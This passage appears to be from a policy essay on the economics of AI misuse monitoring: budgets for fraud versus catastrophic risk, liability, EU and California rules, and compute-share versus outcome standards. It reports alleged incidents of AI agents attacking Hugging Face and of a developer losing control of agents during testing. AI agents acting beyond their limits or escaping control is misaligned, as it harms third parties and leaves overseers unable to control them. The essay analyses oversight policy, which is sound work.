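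A provider could distinguish these two curves after spending the first $1 million, when they predict detection rates of 63% and 29%. A permanent blind spot would be harder to notice. If the monitor could never recognise 1% of violations, early results would look almost the same as on the exponential curve, but $10 million of harm would remain at any budget. The best budget for the existing monitor would barely change, because more of the same monitoring can't remove that harm. The provider would have to find the blind spot by other means, such as random deep checks or red-teaming.

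### Why fraud and catastrophe need separate budgets

The $5 million of harm could describe common fraud, with 10,000 cases of $500 each. An H of 1,000 could describe a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The provider can count frauds and see whether the number falls. But even without monitoring, there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe won't happen within ten years, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the monitor works.

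A provider that covers both risks from one budget can divide it badly. Suppose it has $10 million, fraud follows the exponential curve and catastrophic misuse follows the square-root curve. The first dollar spent on fraud averts $5 of harm, but even the last of the $10 million averts almost $14 if spent on catastrophic misuse, so the provider should spend nothing on fraud. If the catastrophe is ten times less likely than the provider thought, however, fraud should get about $1.1 million. Whether there is a fraud programme at all therefore depends on an estimate that nobody can check. Dividing the budget in proportion to the number of violations found would instead give nearly all of it to fraud, since nearly all the violations found would be frauds.

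It seems better to set each budget separately, using the evidence for that risk, and to make any transfer between them an explicit decision. The two programmes can still use the same guard model.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) helps show what that evidence could be. It divides the study of malicious use into three stages: whether a system can do the harmful task at all (plausibility), how well it does so compared with other tools (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use).

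| Input to the budget | Common fraud | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Observed use, including random checks and victims' reports | Few or no observed cases |
| Harm from a success | Victims' losses | Scenarios and expert judgment |
| What the model adds | Performance tests against existing scam methods | Performance tests on safe substitutes for the real task |
| Detection probability | Tests, plus random checks of real traffic | Mostly tests |

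For a monitoring budget, H should include only the expected harm that the model adds, and a plausible example of misuse doesn't establish how large that is. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise didn't compare the chatbot with other tools such as Google, so it couldn't show how much danger the chatbot added. Later studies with such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

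Observed use is the most direct evidence, but the cases a provider detects may differ systematically from those it misses. Collecting more cases of the kind it already catches can't correct this bias and may make it worse. Analysts can also worry about the wrong people. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the real problem turned out to be criminals who used encryption to hide.

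A provider can probably estimate H for fraud to within a factor of a few, but its estimate for catastrophic misuse could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. On the exponential curve, that hundredfold range changes the best budget by only $4.6 million. On the square-root curve, dividing H by 100 cuts the best budget from $62 million to less than $2 million. Learning how detection responds to spending may therefore be as valuable as estimating the harm more accurately.

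### What makes a provider pay for monitoring

Liability raises k only when victims can trace their losses to the provider and win their cases. If they trace 40% of the harm and win half of those cases (invented figures), the provider bears 20% of the harm and, in the $5 million example, spends nothing on monitoring. Setting damages at five times the harm would correct this, for the same reason that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection.

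That remedy fails for the largest harms, because even a large company can be judgment proof. If a company worth $100 billion helped cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would bear at most 10% of the harm. With H = 1,000 and the square-root curve, that limit would reduce its monitoring budget from about $62 million to about $13 million.

Reputation probably matters most for harms that make the news. A company may fear one widely reported attack much more than thousands of small frauds that nobody connects to its chatbot. Publicity can also discourage monitoring, since a company that monitors more will find more misuse to report.

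But customers who dislike delays and mistaken blocks give a provider a reason to monitor less. If every dollar of monitoring also costs the provider 50 cents in lost profit, a provider that bears 30% of the harm in the $5 million example spends nothing instead of $0.41 million. Some of that lost profit isn't a loss to society, because the customers may be just as happy with a rival. Competition can therefore make a provider more reluctant to monitor than its customers' losses justify. The effect is weaker for customers who want strict monitoring, such as a bank that worries about what its staff might do with a chatbot.

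Violators may also be profitable customers. Suppose a business account earns the provider $300,000 in profit a year and causes $500,000 of harm, of which the provider bears $100,000. The provider gains $200,000 by keeping the account, although society would be better off without it.

### What the law required by late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary code described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter.

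That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as one example of a safety mitigation, alongside refusal training and limiting access to vetted users, but it doesn't set a monitoring budget. Signatories must make their mitigations robust against people who try to defeat them, and can release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable with a safety margin. They must also gather information after release, for instance about breaches of their usage restrictions. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models, so ordinary fraud probably falls mostly outside these duties.

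According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could take enforcement action, such as demanding information or recalling a model, from 2 August 2026. For companies that follow the code, the Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus on whether they keep to it.

California's SB 53 relies more on companies' own promises. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. This definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction but not most everyday misuse, and the law sets no minimum level of user monitoring.

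A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If a company saved a hypothetical $5 million by dropping promised monitoring, and a court counted this as one violation, the penalty would be at most a fifth of the saving. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, although it must still describe how it applies mitigations.

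SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules help only if the company discovers the incident. American law on child sexual abuse material similarly requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it. De Mello Barreto explains that not requiring a search has helped the law survive constitutional challenges, since courts may treat a government-required search as the government's own. A US law requiring companies to scan every conversation would therefore be riskier in court than one requiring only reports.

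Lawsuits may influence budgets more than either set of rules. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. These cases are mostly about how the company designed and described its product, but better monitoring might have reduced some of the alleged harm.

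California's suit of 16 November is more directly about monitoring, though it concerns OpenAI's own agents rather than its users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight before hundreds of its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also argues that the public shouldn't "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, which is the economic argument for raising k.

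Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with restitution, the surrender of related profits and an order to fix the problem. The total penalty would depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the $2,500 rate. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants together, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a hypothetical one million misled Californians, they would total $5 billion.

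No court had ruled on these claims by early December, but a company can respond to the risk before a court rules. The October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If better monitoring reduced the chance of a similar settlement by one percentage point, it would be worth $180 million to the company.

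### How a provider can monitor too much

In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (working paper 1974, journal article 1975), Landes and Posner give a reason to expect too much enforcement from private companies. They were responding to Becker and Stigler's proposal to let private enforcers catch offenders and keep the fines.

Suppose a violation causes $100 of harm, and the state sets the fine at $1,000 so that it needs to catch only one offender in ten. Private enforcers who keep the fines would compete to catch more. A monopolist would enforce less than competing firms, because deterring offenders reduces its income from fines, but Landes and Posner find that it would still enforce too much.

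A provider that bans a user normally collects no fine and loses a customer, so this result doesn't apply directly. It's more relevant when the provider gains from a ban. Removing a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $50 of compute (invented figures) saves the provider $30 a month, and the provider could start to find weak evidence of a violation convincing. Landes and Posner also warn that an enforcer paid per conviction may wait for an offender to complete a crime instead of stopping the attempt. A provider that judged its safety staff by the number of bans would create a similar temptation.

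Penalties can also lead providers to spend the wrong amount on monitoring. Suppose a regulator discovers one monitoring failure in ten and sets the penalty at ten times the harm, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. If a new law then requires companies to report every failure, and they comply, the expected penalty rises to ten times the harm. In the $5 million example, the provider would spend $3.91 million on monitoring instead of $1.61 million.

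A provider can also over-enforce because it ignores what mistakes cost innocent users. Suppose each dollar of monitoring costs these users $1 in blocked answers and lost accounts, and none of that comes back to the provider as lost profit. Society's best budget in the example falls from $1.61 million to $0.92 million. A provider that bears all the harm from misuse would still spend $1.61 million, while one that bears 30% would still spend too little, at $0.41 million. The provider gets the budget right only if it bears exactly half. Raising liability for misuse without any liability for wrongful bans could therefore replace too little monitoring with too much. (If the extra compute made flags more accurate, the cost to innocent users could fall instead, and society would want a larger budget.)

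Providers seem more likely to spend too little than too much on shared tools. Polinsky and Shavell point out that private enforcers can't capture the full benefit of an expensive information system such as a fingerprint database. Similarly, an AI company that paid for a shared record of repeat offenders would protect its rivals' customers as well as its own.

### A minimum share or a required result

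A government could respond to underspending by requiring every provider to devote, say, 1% of its serving compute to guard models. In the $5 million example, a provider that bears 20% of the harm would then spend $1 million instead of nothing. Harm would fall from $5 million to $1.84 million, leaving society about $2.2 million better off after the cost of monitoring. The provider would lose about $370,000, but its competitors would lose money too, which makes the rule easier to accept. Auditors could check the 1% share from compute logs, without observing a catastrophe or measuring how many violations the monitor missed.

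But a share measures effort, which in this field has moved in the opposite direction from results. Anthropic cut its weapons monitoring from 23.7% of serving compute to about 1%, probably with better protection. The new system would fail a 5% minimum that the old one met. A provider could also meet the minimum by running a needlessly large guard model or rechecking harmless conversations. If it halved the compute used to serve users, its monitoring share would double even though its monitoring caught no one new.

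A uniform minimum also treats very different services alike. Suppose a coding tool for verified companies has a $100 million serving bill, the same detection curve and $500,000 a year of possible harm from misuse. A 1% minimum would cost $1 million and avert about $316,000 of that harm.

The alternative is to require a result, such as blocking 80% of violations in unannounced tests while refusing no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests. The provider could meet the standard with a probe, a reasoning monitor or stricter access rules. The EU code tends to favor this approach, since it says companies should get credit for achieving equal or better safety by more efficient means.

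Regulators would need good tests for this, and test scores would still differ from detection in real use. When Goldstein and Sastry wrote in 2024, nobody outside the AI companies was verifying that the companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. An 80% standard is fairly easy to check, because 400 varied tests would measure the detection rate to within about four percentage points. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses no more than one dangerous request in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss. Those attempts would have to be genuinely different from one another, and providers would learn to pass tests that stayed the same for long.

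For fraud and other common misuse, the case for outcome standards looks much stronger, because regulators can compare test results with what happens to victims. The choice is closer for catastrophic misuse, because tests are weakest for the most harmful cases. A temporary minimum for monitoring compute could make sense there, if it covered only dangerous subjects and only the first months after a launch. It would exempt any provider that can show outside testers an equally effective system that uses less compute.
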